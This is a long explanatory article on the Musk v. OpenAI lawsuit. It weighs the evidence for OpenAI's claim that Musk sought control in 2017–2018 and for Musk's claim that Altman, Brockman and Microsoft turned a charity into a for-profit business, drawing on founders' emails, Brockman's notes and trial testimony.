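# Elon Musk versus OpenAI: who sought control of the company

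## OpenAI's founders, its need for money and the two accusations

OpenAI is the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Eleven people, including Elon Musk and Sam Altman, founded it as a charity in December 2015 to safely build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work). Musk left its board in 2018. In the spring of 2026, he argued in federal court in Oakland, California, that OpenAI's leaders had stolen the charity, while they argued that he had wanted the company for himself. OpenAI was by then valued at $852 billion, according to *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (Ortutay, 2026).

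### The people

Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. In 2017 he was also OpenAI's co-chair and its best-known donor. He now has a competing AI company, which he formed in March 2023 as xAI and which is now called SpaceXAI (AppleInsider, *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI*, 2026). Altman was the other co-chair in 2017, but his main job was running Y Combinator ("YC" in the emails), a firm that funds and coaches start-ups. He has been OpenAI's chief executive since 2019.

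Greg Brockman was OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2017 and is now its president. In July 2026 he also took charge of the ChatGPT business, according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026). Ilya Sutskever left Google to join OpenAI and led its research. He has since left and is chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, a small lab he co-founded in 2024, as the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026).

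Shivon Zilis, a venture capitalist who had advised OpenAI since 2016, carried messages between Musk and the others in 2017. "Candidly they were kind of bad at speaking together sometimes," she told the court, as Hinchliffe (2026) reported in *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood*. Zilis sat on OpenAI's board from 2020 to 2023, had twins with Musk in 2021, and left the board when he started his own AI company. She is now an executive at Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company. Her closeness to Musk matters because much of what outsiders know about the 2017 negotiations comes from her texts and summaries. Asked about divided loyalties, she said her allegiance was to the best outcome for humanity.

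### Why a charity

The idea for OpenAI was Altman's. On 25 May 2015 he wrote to Musk that people probably could not stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was coming anyway, it would be better for "someone other than Google" to develop it first. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message from the court record. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit, while the researchers would still earn start-up-like pay. Musk replied that it was "probably worth a conversation".

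Google was the worry because it had bought DeepMind in 2014. Demis Hassabis had co-founded the AI lab in 2010, and both men regarded it as the front-runner. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Tom's Hardware quotes that email, but it also wrongly credits Musk with the line that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". Sutskever and Brockman wrote that to Musk in September 2017, describing his fear and adding that they shared it. Musk was still worried in December 2018, when he wrote that humanity's future was "in the hands of Demis", a message that Tech Emails lists among the trial documents.

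A nonprofit seemed to address this fear because it has no shareholders, so nobody can buy it or demand that it rush out a product to earn a return. Being a nonprofit also helped with hiring. On the day of the launch, when Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the new staff, he told Musk that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side.

The founders set up OpenAI as a nonprofit with no owners, but they left decisions to a handful of people who trusted each other. In June 2015 Altman had proposed a governing group of five: himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires. When it was unclear how to use the technology for the good of the world, the five would decide. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

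Musk had doubts about the nonprofit form. On 20 November 2015 Altman sent him a plan for a Delaware nonprofit whose board would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk replied that the structure "doesn't seem optimal" and that it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". (A C corp is an ordinary American company with shareholders.) OpenAI (2024) opened a timeline with this exchange to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit. The exchange is fairly weak evidence against him, because his specific complaint was that paying researchers a charity's salary topped up with Y Combinator stock would muddle their incentives. Eighteen days later he sent Altman a draft for the launch announcement that described a non-profit "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns". Still, the email does show that Musk knew of the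 alternative from the beginning and did not object to it in principle.

He also wanted a big number. An announcement of $100 million would sound hopeless next to Google's spending, he told Brockman, so they should say $1 billion, and he would cover whatever others did not. The money that arrived was much less. By OpenAI's account, which Fortune (2024) reported, the nonprofit raised under $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. (Ortutay gives Musk's total as $38 million.)

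### The computing bill

This was enough for a year and a half, but in the summer of 2017 Sutskever sent Musk two emails explaining why it soon wouldn't be.

The first, of 12 June, described a change in how researchers use computers. Until recently, he wrote, a large cluster of machines let a lab run more experiments but not run any single experiment faster. A university could therefore keep up with Google, since most progress (he put it at 95%) comes from running big experiments quickly. Now several groups had found ways to use hundreds of GPUs, the graphics chips that train AI systems, together on one experiment a hundred times larger than a single machine could handle. The smallest cluster that could compete had grown 10 to 100 times. This already affected OpenAI's work on the video game Dota 2, where each experiment on even the simple one-against-one version used more than a thousand processor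 cores. The full five-against-five game would need experiments at least ten times larger. Sutskever wanted ten times as many GPUs within one or two months. Musk answered the next morning that they should find the cheapest way to make sure computing power "is not a constraint".

In his second email, of 12 July, Sutskever turned this into a general claim about AGI. He argued that breakthroughs have come from models that take seven to ten days to train. If a run takes much longer, researchers lose track of the work and cannot improve on it. The available hardware therefore limits which discoveries are possible, however clever the researchers are. He granted that several key ideas were still missing, but he expected researchers to find them once they had machines fast enough to test them on. OpenAI had 600 GPUs. He guessed that Google Brain, another of Google's AI teams, had around 100,000 and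 that Facebook's lab had 15,000 to 20,000.

He asked for 5,000, which would have left OpenAI with a twentieth of what he thought Google Brain had. They would have cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the following year, and donors could have paid for that. In February 2016 Altman had asked Musk alone for $20 million a year for three years, according to another document in the Tech Emails index. But Sutskever expected spending on hardware to grow exponentially every year, and he had "reason to believe AGI can ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". Ten billion dollars is roughly seventy times what the nonprofit ever raised from Musk and its other donors together.

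The founders disagreed about how much they could raise in donations. Zilis told Musk in September 2017 that Brockman and Sutskever believed a determined effort could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. Even the higher estimate was far short of the $10 billion, which now looks low, if anything. Sutskever's own lab has nothing to sell, yet it had raised $7 billion before July 2026, when the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to invest, reportedly, another $5 billion, according to 智东西. The lab expects the deal to increase its computing power tenfold within a year, as Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*.

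On this point the two sides of the lawsuit hardly differ. Musk himself told the others in December 2018 that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". People who put in billions generally want a return, and a charity has no shares to sell them. OpenAI has changed its legal form twice since its founding:

- **2015:** The founders create OpenAI, Inc., a nonprofit with no owners, which a board of directors governs.
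- **2019:** The nonprofit sets up a capped-profit company beneath it. Investors can earn a limited return (up to 100 times their money in the first round), anything above the limit goes to the nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board stays in charge.
- **2025:** The business becomes a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds about a quarter of it.

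### What it means to control OpenAI

A company with investors has to decide who is in charge, which everyone had been able to put off while OpenAI was a nonprofit. "Control" can mean at least five different things, though both sides in the dispute talk about it as if it were one.

Majority equity means owning more than half of a company's shares. A majority owner can usually choose the directors, although the founders can write the company's rules so that shares entitle their owners to money but few votes. Board control is the power to appoint or command enough directors to decide the board's votes, and a person can have it with a small stake or none. The chief executive runs the company day to day, hires and fires, and largely determines what the directors hear, but they can dismiss him.

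The last two kinds of power do not appear on any organisation chart. Whoever supplies the money and computing can threaten to stop, which was Musk's main source of leverage while OpenAI was a charity that depended partly on his donations. Someone who has the staff's loyalty can threaten to leave and take them along. In 2017 Musk told Brockman and Sutskever that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, replying that once a company is really on its way to AGI, it matters more than any individual in it.

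If Altman's own account is right, he ran OpenAI without owning any of it. In October 2022, when he had been chief executive for more than three years, he texted Musk that he had no equity in the company and never had. OpenAI chose to publish that message. The board had the power to remove him and did so in November 2023, but he had his job back within days.

Lawyers and political scientists would call this a gap between formal control, the legal right to decide, and effective control, the ability to get one's way regardless of legal rights. The directors in 2023 had formal control and used it, but their decision did not last. So a document that gives a board final authority is weak evidence of who will prevail in a fight, as is one that gives a founder only a quarter of the votes.

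### The two accusations

OpenAI accuses Musk of trying to take control of the company. By its account, he agreed in summer 2017 that OpenAI needed a for-profit company, then demanded a majority of the shares, control of the board and the post of chief executive. When the other founders refused, he proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, predicted that OpenAI would fail without him, and left. On this view, the lawsuit he first brought in 2024, a year after founding a competitor, is an attempt to slow down a rival he could not gain control of by negotiation.

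Musk accuses Altman and Brockman of taking over a charity with the help of Microsoft, which became OpenAI's largest corporate backer. He says that he gave his money to a nonprofit that would develop AI for the good of humanity, and that its leaders turned it into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. His central legal claim is breach of charitable trust, which means violating the duty to use donated property only for the donor's charitable purpose. Musk also claims that the two men unjustly enriched themselves, and Brockman testified that his stake is worth about $30 billion. "It's not OK to steal a charity," Musk told the jury, Ortutay reported. He asked the court to send any damages to OpenAI's charitable arm and to remove Altman from the board.

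Both accusations could be true, since they concern different people and mostly different years. Musk may have wanted to run OpenAI in 2017, and Altman and Brockman may have misused a charity from 2019 onwards. If Musk was pushing for a for-profit company in 2017, it is harder for him to claim that he donated on the understanding that there would never be one. But a donor's ambitions do not obviously change what his donation was for, and refusing to let one man control OpenAI does not by itself entitle the people who refused to profit from it. On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued after the three-year statute of limitations had run out, and the judge accepted that finding and dismissed his claims. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury did not rule on the merits.

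## OpenAI's accusation: Musk sought control in 2017 and 2018

The jury decided the case on the filing deadline, so it never ruled on what had happened among the founders in 2017. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told jurors, "We are here because Mr. Musk didn't get his ..." as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In a March 2024 blog post, OpenAI (2024) wrote that Musk "wanted majority equity, initial board control, and to be CEO", and that he withheld funding while the founders were still discussing those terms.

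Much of the evidence is emails and texts from the time. OpenAI chose which ones to put in its posts and blacked out parts of them. Others came out through Musk's court filings, and *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong, puts both sets in order. The rest of the evidence, including some of the most memorable details, relies on the accounts of people who were suing each other.

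### The agreement to start a company

On 13 July 2017, after a meeting with Musk, Brockman texted Zilis that Musk had said a nonprofit was the right structure early on but "may not be the right one now", and that he and Sutskever agreed. Eight days later Musk forwarded the two men an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, calling it perhaps "another reason to change course". Brockman replied with a plan for OpenAI to be a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit research and hardware company from 2018, and a government project at some unknown date. On 11 August OpenAI's program beat the best human players at one-on-one Dota 2, and Musk wrote that this was the "triggering event" for the next step. OpenAI published all of these messages in December 2024.

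Musk told the jury on 29 April 2026 that the talks were mere "brainstorming", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI's Other Leaders* (2026). Notes of a September 2017 call make this hard to accept. Musk's lawyers had quoted a few words from them to show that he wanted OpenAI to remain essentially philanthropic. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints the whole sentence, in which Musk asked how to move from a nonprofit to an "essentially philanthropic endeavor" structured as a B-corp (the founders' term for a public benefit corporation) or an ordinary company. He wanted the nonprofit to survive "in some form" and promised to get the B-corp under way the next day.

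On 15 September Musk's wealth manager, Jared Birchall, registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. Musk admitted in court to ordering the filing but said the company turned out not to be needed. The registration is good evidence that Musk wanted a for-profit company but almost no evidence that he wanted to dominate one, since the others wanted the company too and Sutskever had proposed keeping the OpenAI name.

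On the call, Sutskever said he preferred a new entity "beholden to the mission" to a nonprofit with an ordinary company attached, and Musk replied that this did "sound better". That exchange fits badly with the comparison Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made between the planned company and a museum store that supports a museum, as Michigan Public (2026) reported.

### How much Musk wanted to own

The founders still had to divide the shares. Zilis spent the last weekend of August listening to Brockman and Sutskever, and sent Musk a summary just after midnight on the 28th. Brockman still leaned towards an equal split, which she thought was wrong. She guessed that the two men would settle for stakes a little above a tenth of Musk's, and would let him have nearly full control if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company. Their one condition that seemed non-negotiable was an "ironclad" agreement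 that no single person would have absolute control of AGI, and that power would be spread out after the first two or three years, whatever happened to them personally.

Musk replied seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and that Zilis should encourage them to start their own company. He didn't say which of the seven items on her list annoyed him, so his reply doesn't prove that he objected to the time limit, but he knew that the others wanted one.

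Brockman described a late-August meeting at which the founders had the argument face to face. It began pleasantly, as Musk had just given his co-founders Teslas and Sutskever gave him a Tesla-related painting in return. Then Brockman's side proposed equal shares. "I decline," Musk said, and asked when Brockman would be "departing OpenAI", according to a news report that SarkariForms reposted. Brockman said he thought Musk was going to hit him. *'I thought he was going to hit me' OpenAI co-founder says* reports that the meeting ended shortly afterwards with Musk announcing that he would withhold funding. Zilis's summary confirms that Brockman wanted equal shares, but the jury had to rely on Brockman, a defendant, for Musk's behaviour in the room.

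A text message of 4 September is better evidence. The sender wrote that Musk "sounded fairly non-negotiable on his equity being between 50-60", meaning per cent. OpenAI attributes the line to Zilis, writing to Brockman, while *OpenAI Email Archives* has Brockman writing to Zilis. Either way, it is a second-hand impression, but it was sent privately, years before anyone sued. Musk himself testified that he had initially sought a majority stake and four of seven board seats, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*.

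Altman went further in his testimony of 12 May 2026. He said that "an early number that Mr Musk threw out" was 90% of the equity, and that though the demand softened, "it always was a majority" (Hairsine, 2026, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*). The text message supports the claim that Musk wanted a majority, but the 90% figure depends on Altman's word, and his honesty was itself in dispute at the trial. The day before Altman testified, Sutskever had confirmed writing a memo in 2023 that accused him of a "consistent pattern of lying" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). OpenAI also alleges, based on the other founders' account of a call, that Musk said he needed the shares to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars.

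Musk defended the proposed split of shares by telling the jury that if he was providing almost all the money, "it seems like initial control would make sense". This is a reasonable position for an investor, and Altman granted that Musk was offering a lot of money and a famous name. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Altman objected that the split ignored the work the others had done, and he wanted to "stand up for Greg and Ilya".

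### The board plan of 13 September

The negotiation covered the board as well as shares. On 4 September, Brockman and Zilis were trying to make sense of a version of the deal in which "all the power rests with the board", and one of them asked what purpose a percentage of the shares would then serve. On 13 September, Musk emailed Sutskever a plan for that board.

As the main buyer in the first investment round, Musk would have the right to appoint four directors. Sutskever, Brockman and Altman would hold three seats, which the ordinary shareholders would elect. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". Each new lead investor or ally would probably bring another director, and the board would also add independent members. He was aiming for 12 directors, or more like 16 if the board really ended up "deciding the fate of the world".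 His share of the votes would have fallen like this:

| Directors | Musk's appointees | Other founders | Newcomers | Musk's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 57% |
| 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| 12 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 33% |
| 16 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 25% |

So Musk would have lost his majority as soon as an eighth director joined. With half the votes, he could have blocked a decision but not forced one through. He called 25% his "min comfort level" and said that if everyone else they had invited onto the board was truly against the founders, "we should probably lose". This doesn't read like a plan for Musk to control the company permanently. In its counterclaims against Musk, OpenAI (2025) quoted his words about unequivocal initial control but stopped just before "but this will change quickly".

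Musk proposed that the board could add a particular person only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. With seven directors, an eighth would need six votes, so any two directors could refuse. Two of Musk's four appointees could therefore have kept out every newcomer and preserved his majority for as long as he liked. This is an inference from the rule; Musk did not say he would use it this way. Any two of the other founders could also have blocked newcomers, which would have stopped Musk from adding allies. But they couldn't have used the veto to dilute his majority, because a deadlock over the eighth seat would have left the board at seven.

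Musk also wrote that he didn't expect to fill his four seats immediately, but he would have kept the right to fill them when a vote mattered.

At the trial, Musk said he had expected to lose control as more investors came in, and he compared the plan to Tesla, where his stake has fallen from a majority to around 15%. That comparison concerns his shares and doesn't address the veto, which was about directors. Tesla is also an odd example of losing control, because Musk still runs it. OpenAI replies that it had no assurance he would ever give up his board majority, and the email supports the company on this narrower point. Musk wrote only that he expected his control to end, without saying when, even though Zilis had told him two weeks earlier that the others insisted on a guarantee.

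Altman testified that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but was unwilling to sign a contract saying so. The email is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Altman also recalled a "hair-raising moment" when the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died. Musk replied with something like he hadn't thought about it much, but "maybe I should pass it to my children". This is again an opponent's recollection, and even in Altman's account Musk was thinking aloud. But the question mattered because Musk's plan tied his four seats to the investment round, so whoever inherited his shares would presumably have inherited the right to appoint those directors, whereas Altman, Brockman and Sutskever could lose their seats by leaving.

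### The "Honest Thoughts" email

Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted. On 19 September they were considering their "final commitment", but the next afternoon they sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts" explaining why they had stopped.

Musk had said he didn't want to control AGI. They didn't accuse him of plotting to seize it, but argued that his statement wasn't enough, because the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control" whether or not he wanted it now. His conduct in the talks had shown them how much control mattered to him, and they thought he might well decide to keep it when the company got close to AGI. By then, their threat to quit would have little effect. They also argued that Musk's fear of an AGI dictatorship under Hassabis was a reason not to build a company "where you could become a dictator if you chose to", especially when another structure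 could avoid the possibility.

The argument is strong, and it doesn't require Musk to be a bad person. Anyone can read a company's rules and see what they allow, but people's intentions can't be inspected and change when the stakes rise. The last step is weak because Brockman and Sutskever did not describe the other structure, and any investor who put in enough money to compete with Google was likely to want some power in return.

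The email is also the best evidence that Musk demanded to be chief executive. The two reminded him that he had said he needed the post "so that everyone will know that you are the one who is in charge", although he also said he hated being one. They wrote this to him during the talks, and he did not dispute it in his replies.

Altman wanted the same job, and Brockman and Sutskever questioned him too. They wrote that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgement because they didn't understand his "cost function", or what he was really trying to achieve. They said his reasons for wanting the title had changed, and asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* led with these doubts when the email emerged from Musk's lawsuit. But Brockman and Sutskever also credited Altman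 with standing his ground on long-term control of AGI when they were ready to sweep the question "under the rug".

They also criticized themselves, writing that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They had not pushed on control because they thought their equity was good enough, and they had not spoken their "full truth" for fear of losing their partners. OpenAI now says that it rejected Musk's terms because they were contrary to its mission. That is true of the final decision, but two of the three people who made it had nearly accepted his terms, partly for money.

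Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He said they could leave and start something themselves or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay, because otherwise he was a fool paying for their start-up. At 3:08 that afternoon, according to the court copy that Internal Tech Emails reproduces, he added that this was "not an ultimatum to accept what was discussed before", which he said was no longer on the table. (OpenAI's post gives both messages the same time, 2:17.) Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

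The second message is probably Musk's best document on this part of the dispute. Within an hour of the others' refusal, he dropped his terms and told them to keep OpenAI a charity or leave. OpenAI's counterclaims quote the first message at length but omit the second. Musk testified that his co-founders "had gone back on what they had agreed on previously", and their own email largely supports him, since they admitted raising their main concerns at the last moment. He also said that they really wanted as many of the shares as possible for themselves, which is harder to reconcile with an email in which they offered to give up their equity to keep working with him.

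According to OpenAI, Musk kept asking for influence. In early October, Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever that Musk wanted them to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for a time and signing an agreement not to poach staff. They never accepted, and Brockman's private notes show that they still preferred a for-profit company.

### The money he withheld

Musk had been giving $5 million a quarter. He stopped in 2017 but kept paying the rent for OpenAI's offices through 2020, according to California Insider's *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial*. The lost donations came to $20 million a year. OpenAI was then spending $30 million a year on computing, Brockman testified, according to TechCentral.ie's *Musk 'was going to hit me,' OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026). LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman stepped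 in to cover salaries and operations.

Savitt told the jury that Musk used his promises of money to bully the other founders. Musk said he had lost confidence in them. The dates don't show which account is right. His $38 million in contributions ran through May 2017, before the hard bargaining began. If Brockman remembers the August meeting correctly, Musk threatened to withhold money right after the others rejected his terms on shares, which looks like pressure. But the condition he put in writing in September was that they commit to staying at OpenAI, and a donor could want that without wanting control.

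### Tesla and Musk's departure

By OpenAI's account, Musk told the others that autumn that it was lucky the for-profit plan had failed, because the company could never have raised enough money. He began to argue instead for merging OpenAI into Tesla, which would have given OpenAI a billion-dollar budget right away. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Weighed Offering Altman Tesla Board Seat, Jury Told* (2026) reported Zilis's testimony that Musk considered offering Altman a seat on Tesla's board around the same time.

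In January 2018 the founders also briefly considered an initial coin offering, raising money by selling a new cryptocurrency. OpenAI says that Musk agreed to it in the middle of the month. On 31 January he rejected it and wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He could think of two paths, a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, and perhaps both at once. The first would need much larger donations and a stronger board. OpenAI summarises this message as a warning that it would fail unless it merged into Tesla, which is stronger than what Musk wrote that day.

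Musk settled on Tesla before dawn the next morning, when he forwarded an email from Andrej Karpathy, a researcher he had recruited from OpenAI to Tesla. Karpathy argued that OpenAI was burning cash and could not reach Google's scale on its existing funding. It could become a business, but building a product from scratch would distract from research, and investors might push it in the wrong directions. Karpathy thought the most promising option was for OpenAI to "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". OpenAI's researchers would help Tesla finish a self-driving system in two or three years, Tesla would sell a lot of cars and trucks, and the revenue would pay for AI research. Musk called this "exactly right" and Tesla "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to Google", though he thought even Tesla had only a small chance.

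OpenAI's counterclaims garble the email by presenting the Tesla merger as a "for-profit pivot", which was Karpathy's phrase for the alternative he thought less promising. They also don't mention that Karpathy wrote the phrase.

A merger would have put OpenAI's research inside a company that Musk ran. In the "Honest Thoughts" email, Brockman and Sutskever had already objected to buying the chip start-up Cerebras through Tesla, because Tesla's duty to maximize shareholder returns differed from OpenAI's mission. Altman testified that Musk tried repeatedly to have Tesla absorb OpenAI and that this would not have fitted the mission. Musk's stated reason was that OpenAI needed more money, and everyone agreed that it did. But the for-profit company, the extra seats on the charity's board and the merger would all have given him more power over OpenAI. The coin offering is an exception, and OpenAI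 itself disclosed that he briefly supported it.

The others declined the merger, and on 20 February 2018 Musk said goodbye to the staff. He told them to pursue the path they saw to raising billions a year, and said he would work on advanced AI at Tesla. Brockman testified that Musk also dismissed the value of being careful, saying there was "no purpose" in the sheep dictating safety if the wolves did not. On the day Musk resigned, Zilis suggested by text that he might be able to get Sutskever to move to Tesla. A month later she reminded him that he was still technically a director of OpenAI and should send Altman a one-line resignation.

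## Musk's accusation: OpenAI's leaders and Microsoft took over a charity

In March 2018, a few weeks after Musk left the board, Altman told Microsoft about plans for a "new commercial venture" that would sell hardware and services for training AI. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open project to gather researchers so that the researchers could then "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

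Musk's complaint is essentially what Scott wrote in an email six years before Musk sued. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted the email on 15 January 2026, in the ruling that sent the case to trial. That ruling, available on FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, is the best guide to Musk's evidence. But a judge at that stage has to read disputed evidence in favour of the person suing, so she was deciding what a jury could reasonably believe, not what had happened.

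### The donations and the assurances

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, a figure that neither side disputed by 2026. Of this, $12.7 million paid the rent on its offices from September 2016 to September 2020, and most of the rest came from his quarterly payments. Some accounts give $45 million, including Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk drops fraud claims v. Sam Altman, OpenAI* (2026), which attributes the number to OpenAI. But OpenAI said in March 2024 that it had raised less than $45 million from him. Musk claimed more than $44 million in his first complaint. Both figures date from before the two sides exchanged records, so the court's figure of about $38 million is probably more accurate.

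Musk says he gave the money to a nonprofit and that its leaders assured him it would stay one. Altman answered his September 2017 email, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman told him through Zilis that he too would like to continue with it. In January 2018, Brockman was still telling Musk that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit, because the moral high ground was its "biggest tool". Musk then paid just under $10 million more in rent after leaving the board.

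OpenAI pointed out that nobody in these messages promised it would be a nonprofit forever, and that most of Musk's money had arrived before anyone sent them. Gonzalez Rogers answered that the timing might affect the damages or the filing deadline, but that a jury could still find the statements false.

### Where the value went

In March 2019 OpenAI announced its capped-profit company. It then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property into the new business. Investors' profits were capped at "north of $250 billion", and the nonprofit would share in the remaining returns only after investors had reached that cap. Five days before the announcement, Altman had sent Musk a draft and assured him that investors understood "they should never expect a profit". The judge found no evidence that Altman told Musk how high the cap was or how much the nonprofit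 was transferring.

Microsoft became the main outside investor, on these terms:

| Date | Microsoft's investment | Most it could get back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from 2025 |

Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive supplier of cloud computing. Under the 2019 agreement, it had the sole right to sell one of OpenAI's models for a year, during which OpenAI couldn't release that model as open source.

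Musk cannot easily argue that all this left the charity poor. In January 2026 OpenAI valued the nonprofit's stake in the business at about $130 billion, nearly a thousand times what Musk and all the other donors together had given. So he has to argue either that the charity should have kept far more or that he donated to support a particular kind of organisation, whatever its eventual value.

### The charitable-trust claim

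Under California law a donor creates a charitable trust by showing that he intends to create one, handing over property and giving it a charitable purpose. Musk's argument has four steps:

1. He gave OpenAI about $38 million.
2. He gave it on two conditions, that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and that it be open source.
3. OpenAI's leaders broke those conditions by moving its staff and technology into a for-profit company and keeping its models closed.
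4. Altman, Brockman, Microsoft and other investors profited at the charity's expense.

The second step is where I would expect most of the difficulty to lie, and it is where OpenAI attacked.

A gift to a charity creates a trust if it is for a specific purpose, such as medical research at a hospital, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. OpenAI's lawyers treated Musk's donations as general gifts and told the jury that they came without conditions, The Decoder (2026) reported. Gonzalez Rogers held that a donor's purpose can be specific even if the charity already shares it, so a condition that a nonprofit stay a nonprofit could be enough to create a trust. The trial had to determine whether Musk had attached his two conditions. The first is harder to believe because by September 2017 he was helping to plan a for-profit company.

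OpenAI also argued that Musk had no right to sue, because state attorneys general usually police charities and because he had given through intermediaries, including donor-advised funds. Such a fund legally owns the money once the donor has paid it in and taken the tax deduction. The judge rejected both arguments. She relied partly on a 2005 case in which a California court let a donor sue over UCLA's use of money donated for a professorship, and she warned that barring suits by donors who gave through intermediaries would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

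### Brockman's private notes

Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's private notes, which they call a diary, when the two sides exchanged documents. In September 2017, during the bargaining over shares, Brockman wrote that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon". He also asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

The entry of 6 November 2017 did him the most damage. By then he and Altman had both reassured Musk about the nonprofit. Musk's lawyers quoted these passages:

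- "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp"
- "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie"
- Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end"
- "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him", and to convert it without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt"

The judge quoted another line from the same entry: "the true answer is that we want him out".

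OpenAI published longer extracts from Brockman's notes the day after her ruling. They help Brockman most with the passage about a lie. His next words were "statement must be, right now we have these concerns", and he then wrote that they wanted to see how much money they could raise. According to OpenAI, Musk was pressing them to "commit" to the nonprofit on his terms, and Brockman was working out why they shouldn't agree. That reading fits the notes better than Musk's, because Brockman was rejecting a promise on the grounds that it would be false.

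OpenAI adds that the preference for a B-corp was no secret. By its account, Zilis had told Brockman and Sutskever that Musk might consider one again in six to nine months. The notes also show some indecision. Sutskever said his preferences were "not set in stone", and Altman mainly wanted the other two to be happy. Their final list ranked a B-corp with an "appropriate control structure" first, a well-funded nonprofit second and quitting third.

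The line about honesty is harder to explain away. Musk's lawyers quoted only part of it. In full, Brockman wrote that they hadn't been honest about still wanting the for-profit "just without him". The missing words help OpenAI a little, because they show that the founders were hiding a wish to exclude Musk more than a wish for a company, which he had shared. But Brockman thought Musk's story would be correct. OpenAI insists in its commentary that "No one ever lied to Elon", but doesn't address Brockman's view that the story would be correct.

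Brockman's "morally bankrupt" line comes after an account of a meeting where Musk doubted that Brockman and his colleagues could raise the money but was "super supportive" of their trying. This makes Brockman look better in 2017 but worse in 2019, when OpenAI created a for-profit company without Musk. In Brockman's defense, Musk had left by choice and told them to pursue their path to raising billions, and the 2019 company sat beneath the nonprofit instead of replacing it. A charity also doesn't belong to its biggest donor, so treating Musk badly wasn't necessarily a breach of trust.

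OpenAI's post leaves out the question about $1 billion and a plan Brockman jotted down a few days after the November meeting, in which he remarked that "it would be nice to be making the billions". Those lines are evidence of a motive, though people can want to be rich without misusing a charity. The longer extracts weaken the claim that Brockman was planning a lie, but he still wanted a for-profit company, wanted Musk gone and believed he himself hadn't been fully honest.

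### Microsoft's alleged role

Musk accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach. To win, he had to show that Microsoft actually knew of the specific wrong and gave substantial help. Microsoft's money plainly helped, so the company disputed that it knew of the wrong.

Besides Scott's email, Musk had notes of an October 2020 meeting at which Microsoft executives worried about getting "caught up in something" because "we are effectively owning" (presumably OpenAI). Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said they needed to think through Musk's view of "closed openai". In 2022, Altman shared a restructuring plan with Microsoft. One of its aims was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk".

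Microsoft replied that nobody had told it of any duty to Musk. OpenAI had stated in each investment agreement that the deal would not breach an obligation to anyone else, and had disclosed no agreement with Musk in its 2016 application for tax exemption. This is a decent defence. Scott was guessing at what donors believed, which doesn't show he knew they had legal rights. The 2022 plan is more awkward for Microsoft, although a company trying to reduce a legal risk could also be trying to obey the law. Gonzalez Rogers thought the evidence went beyond "vague suspicion" and let a jury hear it, but she dismissed Musk's two other claims against Microsoft.

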